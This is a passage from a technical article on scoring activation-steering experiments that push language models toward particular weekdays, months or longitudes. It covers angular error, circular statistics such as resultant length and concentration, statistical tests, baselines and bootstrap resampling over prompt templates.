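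The circle edit did about as well as replacing the whole activation, which is strong evidence for the circle because the whole activation holds everything the model has stored about the new day at that token. The circle edit also beat the five-component edit, but this is much weaker evidence, because the five-component edit left any remaining trace of the original day in place, while the circle edit averaged it out. A fairer comparison would average out the rest of the activation in both cases.

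Erasure is also why the average is a necessary baseline. Removing the original day should pull the logit difference from its unsteered value towards zero, even if steering gives the model no information about the new day. Only an effect larger than that of the average is evidence that steering conveyed the new day.

The paper gives exact figures for a related test on Mistral's weekdays. The test compares the circular probe with a probe fitted in the plane of the weekday ring found with the sparse autoencoder. Both probes come from layer 8, and the researchers also tried them on layer 6.

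| Probe from layer 8 | Applied to layer 8 | Applied to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Fitted in the autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At a logit difference of −2.58, the target is typically about 13 times as probable as the original answer, and at 0.029 the two are about equally probable. The autoencoder's plane works slightly less well in its own layer, but it also works in layer 6, where the other probe fails. Engels and colleagues take this as a hint that the autoencoder found something closer to the feature the network uses, but the results cover only one model and one task.

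None of these averages shows how often Mistral named the target day. A mean of −2.58 could come from a difference of −2.58 in every trial, or from −6.16 in half of them and +1 in the other half. Even if the difference were −2.58 in every trial, a third day could have the highest logit, as in the constructed example. The code is public, so counting Mistral's answers should not be hard.

In another experiment, the researchers did record answers. They moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to 2,100 points, combining 100 angles with 21 distances from the centre, and noted the most probable day at each. They conclude from the resulting map that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

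### Steering towards months in general

Steering a model to name some month does not imply that it can be steered to name a particular one, such as June. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce an autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small groups of vectors instead of single vectors, so that one group can represent a whole ring. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they found the group that best separated month names from other words. They averaged that group's contribution to the activations at month names to get a single steering vector, and made another for weekdays in the same way.

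The test prompts repeated a sentence with an unrelated noun where the name belonged, such as "The class meets on lamp. The class meets on". The researchers added a vector at the noun and summed the next-token probabilities of all the month names or all the weekday names. These are the results at twice the vector's original length:

| Sentences written for | Vector added | All months | All weekdays |
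|---|---|---|---|
| Months | None | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Months | Month | 78.7% | 0.4% |
| Months | Weekday | 7.2% | 43.4% |
| Weekdays | None | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Weekdays | Month | 56.8% | 8.7% |
| Weekdays | Weekday | 0.5% | 80.1% |

Random vectors of the same length raised the totals to only 5.9%, so the effect is specific to these directions. The effect is also strong enough to make a month the likely ending of a sentence that calls for a weekday.

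But this steers towards the class "month", and there is little reason to expect it to favour a particular month. The average of evenly spaced points on a ring lies at the centre, so an average over all the months mostly keeps what they have in common. A total of 78.7% across the months could be 6.6% for each month or 78.7% for June alone.

It helps to split the probability of the target into two factors, where M is the total probability of the class and q is the target's share of that total:

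p(target) = M × q(target)

Dalili and Mahdavi measure M. A logit difference between two months depends only on their shares, because M cancels. Exact match also depends only on the shares if the evaluator picks the most probable month and ignores all other words. The exact-match score can then be perfect even when month names hold only 2% of the probability, about the level that Gupta and colleagues found for day names after ordinary sentences. Measuring steering towards June therefore requires both q and M, with M showing whether the model still names months.

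### Longitude and time zones in a benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes two attributes with an underlying cycle, longitude and time zone. It lists these for 3,552 cities, along with country, continent, language and latitude. The task is to find the part of an activation that carries one attribute and no other. An experimenter takes that part from a run on Tokyo and inserts it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The Cause score is the share of such edits after which the model gives Tokyo's value, here Asia. The Iso score is the share of edits that leave the other attributes, such as the language of Paris, unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

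Both shares count only exact matches, so RAVEL has no wraparound bias, and near misses count as wrong. That hardly matters for continent, which has six values, but longitude has 317 in the data. Huang and colleagues accept an error of up to 2 for latitude and longitude, but they describe this rule for selecting the cities and prompts that Llama 2 7B gets right, not for scoring the edits. Even if the error were computed as a plain difference, the rule would go wrong only for longitudes within 2° of the 180° meridian.

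Tokenization is a bigger concern than the seam, because both scores are defined on a single predicted token and Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits. If the comparison covers only the first digit, 99 and 100 count as different longitudes, while 12 and 120 count as the same one.

The researchers say explicitly that they used first tokens for numerical answers in a related test, in which linear classifiers predicted the attributes from one layer's activations. On unseen cities, the classifiers' accuracy was 68% for time zone and 13% for longitude. The low longitude accuracy is poor evidence that the activations lack information about longitude. Heinzerling and Inui's regression, which treated longitude as a quantity, explained 79% of the variance in the longitudes that a larger Llama 2 model gave.

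Time zones raise a different problem, because their labels are mostly names such as America/Chicago and Asia/Shanghai. Clocks in Singapore and Shanghai show the same time, so a model that answers Asia/Singapore instead of Asia/Shanghai fails exact match with an error of zero hours. Converting the names to offsets from universal time would fix this but bring back the wraparound problem, because UTC+13 and UTC−11 are 24 hours apart and show the same time on different dates. Experimenters should score the offsets on a 24-hour cycle if only the clock time matters, and on a line if the date matters too.

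Anyone rescoring the coordinates should also check their signs, because a sample prompt gives the latitude of Rio de Janeiro as 23, although the city lies 23° south.

### Angular error

The angular error measures a miss the shorter way round. For an answer a and a target t in a cycle of period P,

e = min(|a − t|, P − |a − t|)

Multiplying by 360°/P converts steps into degrees, so one step is 51.4° for weekdays and 30° for months. *ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same distance, in radians, to train a model that predicts angles such as wind directions.

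Hazra gives a signed form, with a and t as angles:

Δ = atan2(sin(a − t), cos(a − t))

The function atan2 returns the angle of a point from its two coordinates, so Δ always lies between −180° and 180°. Its sign separates overshoot from undershoot only if a positive sign means the direction of the requested rotation. If it means "later in the week" instead, forward and backward edits that stop a day short have errors of −1 and +1 day, which cancel in an average.

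Another common penalty is one minus the cosine of the error. It equals half the squared straight-line distance between the two points on a unit circle, because

(cos a − cos t)² + (sin a − sin t)² = 2(1 − cos(a − t))

For months, the penalties compare as follows:

| Miss | Exact match | Angular error | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 1 month | 1 | 30° | 0.13 |
| 2 months | 1 | 60° | 0.50 |
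| 3 months | 1 | 90° | 1.00 |
| 4 months | 1 | 120° | 1.50 |
| 5 months | 1 | 150° | 1.87 |
| 6 months | 1 | 180° | 2.00 |

The angular error increases by the same amount with each additional month. One minus the cosine penalizes near misses only lightly and is nearly the same for an error of five months as for six, but it has the advantage that its average depends on scatter and bias in a simple way. Squaring the angular error before averaging puts the most weight on the largest misses.

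Evaluators can also choose between the mean and the median error. Three constructed sets of month answers show how much the choice matters:

| Answers | Exact match | Mean error | Median error | Mean of 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% off by one | 60% | 0.4 months | 0 | 0.05 |
| 60% right, 40% off by six | 60% | 2.4 months | 0 | 0.80 |
| All off by one | 0% | 1 month | 1 month | 0.13 |

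The 60/20/20 example from the discussion of wraparound bias is in the top row, and its mean error is now 0.4 months for both December and June. Exact match and the median are the same for the top two rows, even though their misses are very different. A few outliers have little effect on the median, which helps with continuous angles. But the median is too coarse for discrete answers, because it drops to zero as soon as more than half of them are right.

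### What guessing and doing nothing would score

A model with a mean error of 1.7 days does no better than one that names weekdays uniformly at random. Of the seven possible answers, one is right, two are off by one day, two by two days and two by three days, so random guessing has a mean error of 2 × (1 + 2 + 3)/7 = 12/7 days. In general, for a cycle of period P, the mean error of random guessing is P/4 steps if P is even and (P² − 1)/(4P) steps if P is odd.

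| | Weekdays | Months | Continuous angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, guessing | 14.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Mean error, guessing | 12/7 steps (88.2°) | 3 steps (90°) | 90° |
| Median error, guessing | 2 steps | 3 steps | 90° |
| Mean of 1 − cosine, guessing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean error, edit without effect | 2 steps | 3.27 steps | 90° |

If every value is the target equally often, a model that always gives the same answer has the same mean error as one that guesses at random. In Hazra's simulations of wave directions, a model that ignored location had a mean error of 76°, only 14° better than guessing, while the best spatial model had a mean error of 34°.

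The last row assumes that each value other than the source is the target equally often. If the edit does nothing, the model keeps giving the source value, and the error is the distance from source to target, which averages 2 steps for weekdays. Random guessing has a mean error of 1.71, so an edit that damages the model so badly that it names days at random looks like a modest success. If all the targets are one day away from the source, doing nothing gives an error of 1, which is better than the 1.71 from guessing.

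A rescaled score makes such results easier to read. Mueller and colleagues rescale the logit difference m in this way when they test whether a part C of a network explains the behaviour of the whole network N:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The symbol ∅ stands for the network with all its components disabled. A score of 0 means that the part recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the whole network. The same idea works for the mean angular error ē, where perfect steering has an error of 0:

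S = 1 − ē / min(ē_guessing, ē_unsteered)

Here ē_unsteered is the error of the model's unedited answers, measured against the same targets. Because S uses the smaller of the two baselines, neither random answers nor an edit with no effect can score above zero. A mean error of one day gives S = 1 − 7/12 = 0.42 when the targets are all six other weekdays, but S = 0 when the targets are only one day away.

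The averaging has to come before the division, because the unsteered error of a single trial can be zero. Where experimenters have also replaced the whole activation, as Engels and colleagues did, they can use the error of that edit in place of the ideal 0:

S = (ē_base − ē) / (ē_base − ē_full)

Here ē_base is the smaller baseline and ē_full is the error after full replacement. This version does not penalize the steering method for mistakes the model makes even with the right activation.

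### Opposite targets and full turns

If the period is even, one value lies exactly opposite each target, and a miss there could count as either an overshoot or an undershoot. December, for example, is both six months before June and six months after it. Hazra's formula assigns +180° by convention, but rounding can produce −180° instead. Experimenters should count these misses separately, or their arbitrary signs will skew the balance between overshoot and undershoot. The unsigned error is unaffected. Weekdays do not have this problem, because no day lies exactly opposite another.

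The sign of the error is harder to interpret when the target is opposite the source, as it is in one out of eleven swaps in the month trials of Engels and colleagues. Steering from January to July might stop short at March going forward, or at November going backward. Ring steering goes in one direction by design, so the experimenter can still identify undershoot. Linear steering passes near the middle of the ring and has no preferred direction around it, so only the unsigned error makes sense, and it is four months for both March and November.

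Angular error also discards complete laps. Fifteen months forward from January is April, and so is three months forward. This loses nothing on a fitted ring, because one and a quarter laps end at the same point as a quarter of a lap, so both edits add the same vector. But laps matter if the prompt includes the year, or if the experimenter rotates the activation gradually and wants to know whether the output kept up. For a gradual rotation, the experimenter has to record the answer after each small step and add up the signed moves, because the final answer is the same with or without the extra lap. This works as long as the answer never moves by half a cycle or more in one step.

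Ordinary weekday questions can contain a full turn too. The prompt "Seven days from Monday is" has the answer Monday, so a model that just repeats the day gets it right. Seven of the 49 weekday prompts are like this.

### When a near miss is simply wrong

Exact match is still a reasonable measure. Weekdays are discrete, and someone who arrives on Friday for a Saturday appointment has the wrong day, as does someone who arrives on Tuesday. Exact match also suits tests of a causal hypothesis, because if the hypothesized program predicts Saturday and the network answers Friday, the network is not running that program on that input. Finally, exact match assumes less about why an answer is close to the correct one. A model might answer Friday because the word is common in its training text, and angular error would count that coincidence as partial success.

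These arguments for exact match are convincing for judging whether an answer is right, but less so for comparing steering methods and improving them. A method that always stops one day short may only need a larger rotation, while a method whose misses scatter over the whole week has a different fault. Exact match gives both a score of zero. It is also harder to justify for finer cycles, since few people would call a longitude of 30° simply wrong when the target is 31°.

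For weekdays and months, evaluators can report both, because the mean error is the product of how often the model misses and how far:

ē = (1 − A) × ē_miss

Here A is the exact-match accuracy and ē_miss is the mean error among the wrong answers. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other values, ē_miss is 2 days for weekdays and 3.27 months for months. The two constructed sets above with 60% accuracy have ē_miss values of one month and six months. Only A matters for the appointment, but an ē_miss close to one step suggests that the edit moves the answer to the right part of the cycle.

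## Mean direction, resultant length and concentration

Two constructed sets of month answers both have a mean angular error of one month. In the first, every answer is one month after the target. In the second, half the answers are correct, a quarter are two months early and a quarter are two months late. The mean angular error doesn't distinguish a steady overshoot from scatter around the right month because it ignores the sign of each error. A plain average of the signed errors is also unreliable, as shown earlier. Statisticians who study compass bearings and times of day avoid both problems by representing each angle as an arrow of length one and averaging the arrows.

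### Averaging on a circle

Each value first becomes an angle. The conversion given by Tasdan (2026), in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions*, is 360° times the value, divided by the period. With the months numbered 1 to 12, January lies at 30°, June at 180° and December at 360°, which is the same as 0°. An angle θ then stands for an arrow of length 1 with the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and the average arrow has the coordinates

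C = (1/n) Σ cos θ_i

S = (1/n) Σ sin θ_i

The mean direction is the angle of this arrow, atan2(S, C). The mean resultant length is its length:

R = √(C² + S²)

To summarise output probabilities instead of a list of answers, the evaluator weights each month's cosine and sine by its probability.

In the example used earlier to show wraparound bias, the model named the target month 60% of the time and each neighbouring month 20% of the time. For the December target:

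| Answer | Share | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | 0.2 | 330° | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| December | 0.6 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| January | 0.2 | 30° | 0.866 | 0.5 |

The weighted cosines add up to C = 0.173 + 0.6 + 0.173 = 0.946, and the sines cancel, so S = 0. The mean direction is 0°, which is December, and R is 0.946. With June as the target, every arrow turns by 180°, so the mean direction becomes 180°, which is June, and R stays the same. Moving the seam also turns all the arrows by the same angle, so it cannot change R or the month in the mean direction.

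A common programming error is to compute the angle as the arctangent of S/C. For the June target this is the arctangent of 0/−0.946, which is 0°, so the program returns December. Tasdan's formula avoids this by adding 180° whenever C is negative, and atan2 does the same automatically.

The mean direction often falls between two values. If 60% of the answers are December and 40% are January, it is 11.9°, or 0.4 months, past December. When R is 0, the mean vector has no length and therefore no direction, but software may still print an angle because of rounding errors. Answers split evenly between two opposite months also give an R of 0, so this value doesn't prove that the answers are random.

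R falls as the spread grows, and several measures of spread come from it. Berens (2009), in *CircStat*, a paper on a widely used software toolbox, defines the circular variance as 1 − R and gives two analogues of the standard deviation:

circular standard deviation = √(−2 ln R)

angular deviation = √(2(1 − R))

Both are in radians. In the example, the circular variance is 0.054 and the circular standard deviation is 0.332 radians, which is 19.0° or 0.63 months. Unlike the linear standard deviation, the circular standard deviation is the same for June and December.

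The angular deviation is 18.8°, so choosing between it and the circular standard deviation makes little difference here. *Compositional Periodic Spline Approximation for Circular Density Data in Bayes Spaces* (Machalová, Heckenbergerová and Hron, 2026) describes the angular deviation as an approximation for highly concentrated data. The two measures differ more when the data are more scattered. For example, a sample in Berens's paper with R = 0.45 has an angular deviation of 60° and a circular standard deviation of 72°. Researchers should state which one they report, especially since CircStat's function for the standard deviation returns the angular deviation by default.

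R is easy to misread because it stays high even when the spread is considerable. *One Direction*, a tutorial for psychologists, reports an R of 0.77 and a circular standard deviation of 41° for one experimental condition. If a model's answers about months had that spread, they would typically miss by more than a month. Reporting the standard deviation in steps of the cycle alongside R makes the spread clear.

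### What the concentration parameter adds

Many papers on circular data also report a concentration parameter, κ. It belongs to the von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve on the circle that plays much the same role as the normal distribution does on a line:

f(θ) = exp(κ cos(θ − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here μ is the mean direction. The curve is flat at κ = 0 and narrows around μ as κ grows. The modified Bessel function I₀ is the average of exp(κ cos θ) over the circle, and it makes the total probability equal 1.

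The average of cos θ · exp(κ cos θ) over the circle is another Bessel function, I₁(κ). Dividing it by I₀(κ) gives the mean cosine of the distance from μ. The sines cancel because the curve is symmetric, so this mean cosine is the resultant length:

R = I₁(κ) / I₀(κ)

To estimate κ, an analyst inserts the observed R and solves for κ numerically, as *Phase Coupled Firing of Prefrontal Parvalbumin Interneuron With High Frequency Oscillations* does for the timing of nerve impulses. CircStat uses an approximation from Nicholas Fisher's textbook on circular data. For R of at least 0.85 it is

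κ ≈ 1 / (R³ − 4R² + 3R)

A resultant length of R = 0.946 gives a concentration of κ ≈ 9.6. A von Mises curve this narrow is close to a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/√κ radians, here 18.5°.

The estimate of κ depends on the data only through R, so it gives no information about the spread beyond R and ranks steering methods in the same order. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025), which measures how alike a language model's token vectors become, notes that comparing R and comparing κ give similar results for sets of vectors with the same number of dimensions.

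Reporting κ can add only the claim that the answers follow a von Mises distribution. That claim means little for weekdays and months, because the von Mises curve assigns probability to every angle between June and July, where no answer can fall. There is also no strong reason to expect real data to have this shape. Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2018), in *Circular data in biology*, point out that the von Mises distribution lacks the kind of general mechanism that makes normal distributions common.

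The fitted von Mises curve can differ greatly from the distribution of a model's answers. For example, if a steered model gives the target month 95% of the time and the opposite month 5% of the time, then R = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and κ ≈ 5.3. If the twelve months had probabilities proportional to a von Mises curve with this κ, the target would get only 47%, and fewer than one answer in 80,000 would be the opposite month. The curve therefore implies frequent small errors instead of the model's occasional six-month errors.

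κ also exaggerates differences between methods that are almost perfect. If 99% of the answers are right and the rest are off by one month, κ is about 370. At 99.9% it is about 3,700, and at 100% it is infinite, although R has only risen from 0.9987 to 1. An average of κ over targets therefore mostly reflects the easiest ones. It seems best to report R for weekdays and months, and to keep κ for outputs with many possible values, such as hue or longitude, after checking that the curve fits.

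### Aim and consistency

The mean direction and R can be calculated for errors as well as for answers. Let Δ_i be the signed error of answer i, the answer minus its target as an angle. The average arrow of these errors has a length R and a direction Δ̄, the mean signed error. By the definition of the cosine, the first coordinate of an arrow with this length and direction is R cos Δ̄. But the first coordinate of an average arrow is also the average of the cosines. Both expressions describe the same number, so

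(1/n) Σ cos Δ_i = R · cos Δ̄

This holds for any set of errors, with no assumption about their distribution. It splits the mean cosine into consistency, R, and aim, cos Δ̄. The penalty of one minus the cosine, discussed earlier, averages 1 − R cos Δ̄. Some constructed sets of month answers show how the two factors combine:

| Answers | R | Mean signed error | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 20% one month early, 20% one month late | 0.946 | 0° | 0.946 |
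| 50% right, 25% three months early, 25% three months late | 0.5 | 0° | 0.5 |
| All two months late | 1 | 60° | 0.5 |
| 60/20/20 around a month two months late | 0.946 | 60° | 0.473 |
| All six months off | 1 | 180° | −1 |
| Spread evenly over the year | 0 | None | 0 |

Steering that always lands two months late has an R of 1, even though it never produces the target month. Its mean cosine is the same as for answers that are right half the time and spread evenly around the circle otherwise. Requesting a smaller rotation may correct the constant error, but changing the requested rotation does not remove scatter.

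Some published evaluations confuse the two factors or combine them in one score. Hazra computes R for the errors of predicted wave directions and describes values close to 1 as highly accurate predictions. That is true only if the mean signed error is near zero, because a model whose predictions were always off by 60° in the same direction would also score 1. The study also reports the mean size of the errors, which would reveal such an offset, so the wording is a bigger problem than the evaluation. Pathak and colleagues use an error measure based on the cosine of each difference. It penalises both poor aim and poor consistency, but a bad score doesn't show which caused it.

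For steering, the calculation has to use each trial's error, which is the answer's angle minus the target's angle, so a hit is always at 0°. The R of the answers themselves is close to 0 even when steering works well, because steering towards all twelve months spreads the answers around the year.

Combining targets can make consistent errors look like scatter. Suppose steering is always one month late for half the targets and always one month early for the other half. The combined errors have a mean of 0° and an R of 0.866, even though R is 1 for each target. Rings with unevenly spaced values could plausibly cause errors like this, so it is worth calculating the mean and R for each target before combining them.

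### Spread within a prompt and across prompts

An R of 0.946 can describe the output probabilities for one prompt or the answers to many prompts. The formula is the same, but for one prompt R measures how concentrated the probabilities are around one part of the cycle, while across prompts it measures how closely the answers to differently worded questions agree.

The same confusion occurs in brain research. *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* discusses a measure of how consistent the phase difference between two brain signals is, calculated as the resultant length of the phase differences. Some studies average over repeated trials at one moment, and others average over time within a single trial. Both use the same name for the result, although the paper describes the equations as having "identical form but quite different meaning".

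In a constructed example, an experimenter steers two models towards June on ten prompts each. On every prompt, Model A gives June a probability of 60%, and May and July 20% each. Model B gives a single month a probability of 100% on each prompt, and that month is June on six prompts, May on two and July on two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average R within a prompt | 0.946 | 1 |
| R of the most probable answers across prompts | 1 | 0.946 |
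| R after pooling the probabilities | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Exact match | 100% | 60% |

Pooling means averaging the output probabilities over all the prompts before calculating R. Both models have the same pooled distribution, so any measure calculated from it is the same for both. Yet steering works for every wording in model A and fails for four out of ten in model B. Taking only the most probable answer also discards information, namely all of model A's uncertainty. A user who samples answers from model A would get the wrong month 40% of the time.

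The average arrow of the pooled distribution is the average of the prompts' own arrows. Its length, the pooled R, equals the average R of the individual prompts when their arrows all point the same way and is smaller when they don't, so a gap between the two is a useful sign of disagreement between prompts. For example, if the model puts all its probability on a different month for each of twelve prompts, each prompt has an R of 1 but the pooled R is 0.

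*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) pools in this way. For each value of a concept, it averages the output distributions over all prompts whose correct answer is that value. The average reasonably describes the model's typical output, but it could be wide either because individual answers are uncertain or because answers differ between prompts. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) keeps the wordings separate in one analysis and compares the steering paths for paraphrased prompts, for example from Monday to Wednesday and from January to July. For waves, Hazra reports both kinds of measure, the R of the errors across locations and the average resultant length of the distribution predicted at each location.

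If the evaluator pools the raw probabilities, prompts that make a month name more likely get more weight. With the two types of weekday prompt that Gupta and colleagues compared, a prompt of one type would count about 35 times as much as a prompt of the other. Dividing each prompt's month probabilities by their total before pooling gives all prompts the same weight.

### How chance raises R in small samples

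Even random answers rarely cancel completely, so R tends to be too high in small samples. Kutil (2012), in *Biased and Unbiased Estimation of the Circular Mean Resultant Length*, calculates the size of this bias for R², the square of the resultant length. (It has nothing to do with the R² that measures how well a regression fits.)

Let ρ be the resultant length for the whole population of answers, from which the experimenter observes n independent ones. Multiplying out the squared length of the average arrow gives n² terms, each the cosine of the difference between two answers, divided by n². In n of these terms an answer is paired with itself, and the cosine is 1. The other n(n − 1) terms pair two independent answers and average ρ². Therefore

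E[R²] = 1/n + ρ²(n − 1)/n = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n

For completely random answers, ρ is 0 and the expected R² is 1/n. The square root of this is a typical value of R:

| Number of random answers | Typical R |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

An R of 0.3 from twelve prompts is no evidence that steering had any effect. The upward bias in R² is small when the answers are consistent. For example, with ten answers and ρ = 0.946, the expected R² is 0.906, compared with a true value of 0.896.

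Solving the equation for ρ² gives an unbiased estimate of ρ², (nR² − 1)/(n − 1). It can be negative when R is small, and its square root tends to underestimate ρ. Kutil's simulations also show that the correction makes the estimate more variable, so its total error is usually no smaller than plain R's unless ρ is close to 0. Plain R seemed more robust for a distribution with only a few distinct values, as is the case for weekdays and months.

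The correction matters most when two methods have different numbers of trials. For example, if method A has R = 0.30 on 100 prompts and method B has R = 0.40 on ten, the unbiased estimates of ρ² are 0.081 for A and 0.067 for B, so B no longer scores higher. Another solution is to draw equal numbers of observations from both groups, as *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* does when comparing how closely nerve impulses follow a brain rhythm in two phases of a task.

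The concentration parameter κ has the same problem. R Documentation's *Estimate Kappa*, the manual page for a common software function, warns that the usual estimate is seriously biased when the sample and R are both small. The function offers a correction intended for fewer than 16 observations. Five random answers with the typical R of 0.45 would give a κ of about 1, although the true value is 0.

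This bias does not affect R within a single prompt if the experimenter calculates R from the output probabilities, because these give the whole distribution and so there is no sampling error. The bias does apply when the experimenter samples answers or generalises from the tested prompts to others.

### Tests for a direction and for a target

The Rayleigh test estimates how often answers drawn uniformly from the circle would produce an R at least as large as the observed one. For large samples the p-value is close to exp(−nR²), and Berens gives a formula that also works for small ones:

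p = exp(√(1 + 4n + 4n²(1 − R²)) − (1 + 2n))

With twelve answers and R = 0.5, p is 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test is meant for continuous angles, but it also works with a few discrete values. Humphreys and Ruxton (2017), in *Consequences of grouped data for testing for departure from circular uniformity*, simulated angles and grouped them into 12, 8 or 4 categories. The test still gave false positives about 5% of the time and lost little power. It was also as powerful as three tests designed for grouped data. It should therefore be adequate for months and weekdays, although the evidence comes from simulations rather than theory.

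Some textbooks recommend multiplying R by a correction factor for grouped data, which is 1.012 for twelve categories. Humphreys and Ruxton found that this hardly improves the test. The correction is also wrong in principle for steering, because it compensates for rounding continuous angles, and answers such as "June" are not rounded angles. If every answer were June, the corrected R would be 1.012, but an average of arrows of length 1 cannot be longer than 1.

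A significant Rayleigh test shows only that the answers favour some direction. The V-test uses the target as well:

V = nR cos(θ̄ − target)

By the identity for aim and consistency, V is n times the mean cosine of the errors. Under the hypothesis of uniform answers, V√(2/n) approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and large positive values are evidence against the hypothesis. The analyst must choose the direction before seeing the data, which is easy in steering experiments because the experimenter sets the target in advance.

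A significant V-test does not mean that steering reached the target. If twelve answers are all two months late, none is right, but the mean cosine is 0.5, V is 6 and the test statistic is 2.45, so the test rejects uniformity with a one-sided p of 0.007. In simulations by Landler and colleagues, specifying a direction that was wrong by 20° reduced the V-test's power by less than five percentage points. When the direction was wrong by 45°, the V-test was still about as powerful as the Rayleigh test.

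Landler and colleagues therefore insist on reporting a confidence interval for the mean direction alongside the test. A narrow interval that includes the target supports the claim that steered answers center on it, while an interval that excludes the target counts against that claim. For ten answers with the 60/20/20 pattern, Berens's formula gives a 95% interval of ±13.5°, or less than half a month on either side. The formula gives no interval when the answers are very scattered, which for twelve answers means R is below 0.40.

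The Watson–Williams test compares the mean directions of two or more groups, such as the errors of two steering methods. It relies on the effect of pooling: if the groups point in different directions, the arrow for all the answers together is shorter than the groups' own arrows would suggest. For s groups with N answers in total, the statistic is

F = (1 + 3/(8κ)) × (N − s)(ΣL_j − L) / ((s − 1)(N − ΣL_j))

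where L_j is the number of answers in group j times its R, and L is the same product for all the answers pooled. Take ten answers around June and ten around August, both with the 60/20/20 pattern. Each group has L_j = 9.46, and the pooled answers have L = 16.4. F is then about 44, when anything above 4.4 would be significant at the 5% level.

Weekdays and months fit the test's assumptions badly. According to Berens, the test assumes that every group follows a von Mises distribution with the same concentration κ, that each group has at least five answers, and that any bins are no wider than 10°. Hours on a 24-hour clock are 15° apart, months 30° and weekdays about 51°, so all three exceed the bin limit. A precise steering method and a crude one are also unlikely to produce answers with equal concentration.

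The Watson–Williams test has also performed poorly on continuous data. In *Advice on comparing two independent samples of circular data in biology*, Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper (2021) used simulations to evaluate 18 tests for comparing two groups. Only eight kept the false positive rate near 5% in all situations, and Watson–Williams was not among them, at least for small samples. They recommend either Watson's U², which compares the ranks of the observations, or a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) that treats the sines and cosines as two ordinary outcomes.

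Both alternatives respond to differences in spread as well as direction, so a significant result does not establish that two methods differ in direction. They also assume independent groups, but experimenters usually run competing steering methods on the same prompts. A permutation test can use this pairing. The analyst repeatedly swaps the two methods' results on randomly chosen prompts and counts how often the difference in mean cosine is at least as large as the observed one.

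### A fair comparison and the unit of resampling

Without steering, a model rarely gives answers spread uniformly around the cycle. A model that answers correctly names the source value every time, so an edit with no effect leaves R at 1. With twelve such answers, the Rayleigh test gives a p-value below one in ten million. If the target is two months from the source, every answer is two months from the target, and the V-test gives the same p of 0.007 as before. Both tests correctly reject uniformity, but the answers were already non-uniform before the edit.

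The unsteered model is a better comparison. An analyst can calculate the cosine of the error with and without steering, on the same prompts and targets, and test whether the average improves. If the targets are all the values other than the source, an edit with no effect has a mean cosine of −1/(P − 1), because the cosines over a full cycle add up to 0 and the source's own cosine, which is left out, is 1. This mean is −0.09 for months and −0.17 for weekdays. Random answers average 0, so an edit that only damages the model can appear to improve the result, as it can with the mean angular error. Also comparing the edit with others of equal length in random directions, as Gupta and colleagues do in one of their steering experiments, guards against this.

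All these tests also assume independent answers. Steering experiments usually build their prompts from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the day or month. Trials that share a template tend to have similar errors. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, turn 20 templates into 140 prompts by inserting each weekday. Adding source and target values multiplies the number of trials without adding new wordings.

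In a hypothetical experiment, ten templates each produce 100 trials, and the outcome depends only on the template's wording. Steering is always correct for six templates, always one month late for two and always one month early for two. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04 months for the mean signed error. Treating each template as one observation gives about ±0.4 months, and only this wider interval describes what to expect from new wordings.

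Ignoring the templates can also make random error look like an effect. Suppose each of ten templates leads to the same random error in all of its 100 trials. R² is then typically 1/10, because there are only ten independent errors. At that R², a Rayleigh test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ if it treats all 1,000 trials as independent, but 0.38 if it uses one error per template.

The bootstrap handles this by resampling whole templates. The analyst draws as many templates as the experiment used, with replacement, keeps all of each template's trials, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Gupta and colleagues resample the twelve sentence stems of their hour-prediction experiment in this way. In a permutation test, the analyst should likewise swap all of a template's results together. Five templates allow only 32 possible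 swaps, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.03, however many trials each template supplies.

The mean cosine suits bootstrapping over templates better than R. It is an ordinary average, so small samples don't bias it. Bootstrapping R adds the small-sample bias a second time, because each resample treats the observed templates as the whole population. Resampling can't show how much a result depends on the wording if the experiment uses a single sentence form, as the month trials of Engels and colleagues do.

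## Telling partial success from no effect and from breakdown

Different steering failures can produce the same mean angular error and mean cosine. In the constructed results below, an experimenter tries to steer a model towards June on prompts that would otherwise lead to December, with 120 trials for each of three edits.

| | Guessing | Late | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 for each month | 120 September | 60 June, 60 December |
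| Mean angular error | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Mean cosine of the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean cosine of twice the error | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The split edit is a partial success. It works half the time and otherwise leaves the source value in place, so a stronger edit might help. The late edit always goes three months too far, which a smaller rotation may correct. The guessing edit has destroyed the model's information about the month. R distinguishes only the late edit from the other two, because it is zero for both the split edit's two opposite peaks and the guessing edit's even spread.

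### Doubling the angle

Doubling every error before averaging distinguishes guessing from a split. An error of 180° becomes 360°, the same direction as 0°, so the June and December answers point the same way and their average arrow has length 1. Evenly spread guesses stay evenly spread, so they still cancel. The late answers move from 90° to 180°, so their average arrow also has length 1 but points the opposite way, which the table shows as −1.

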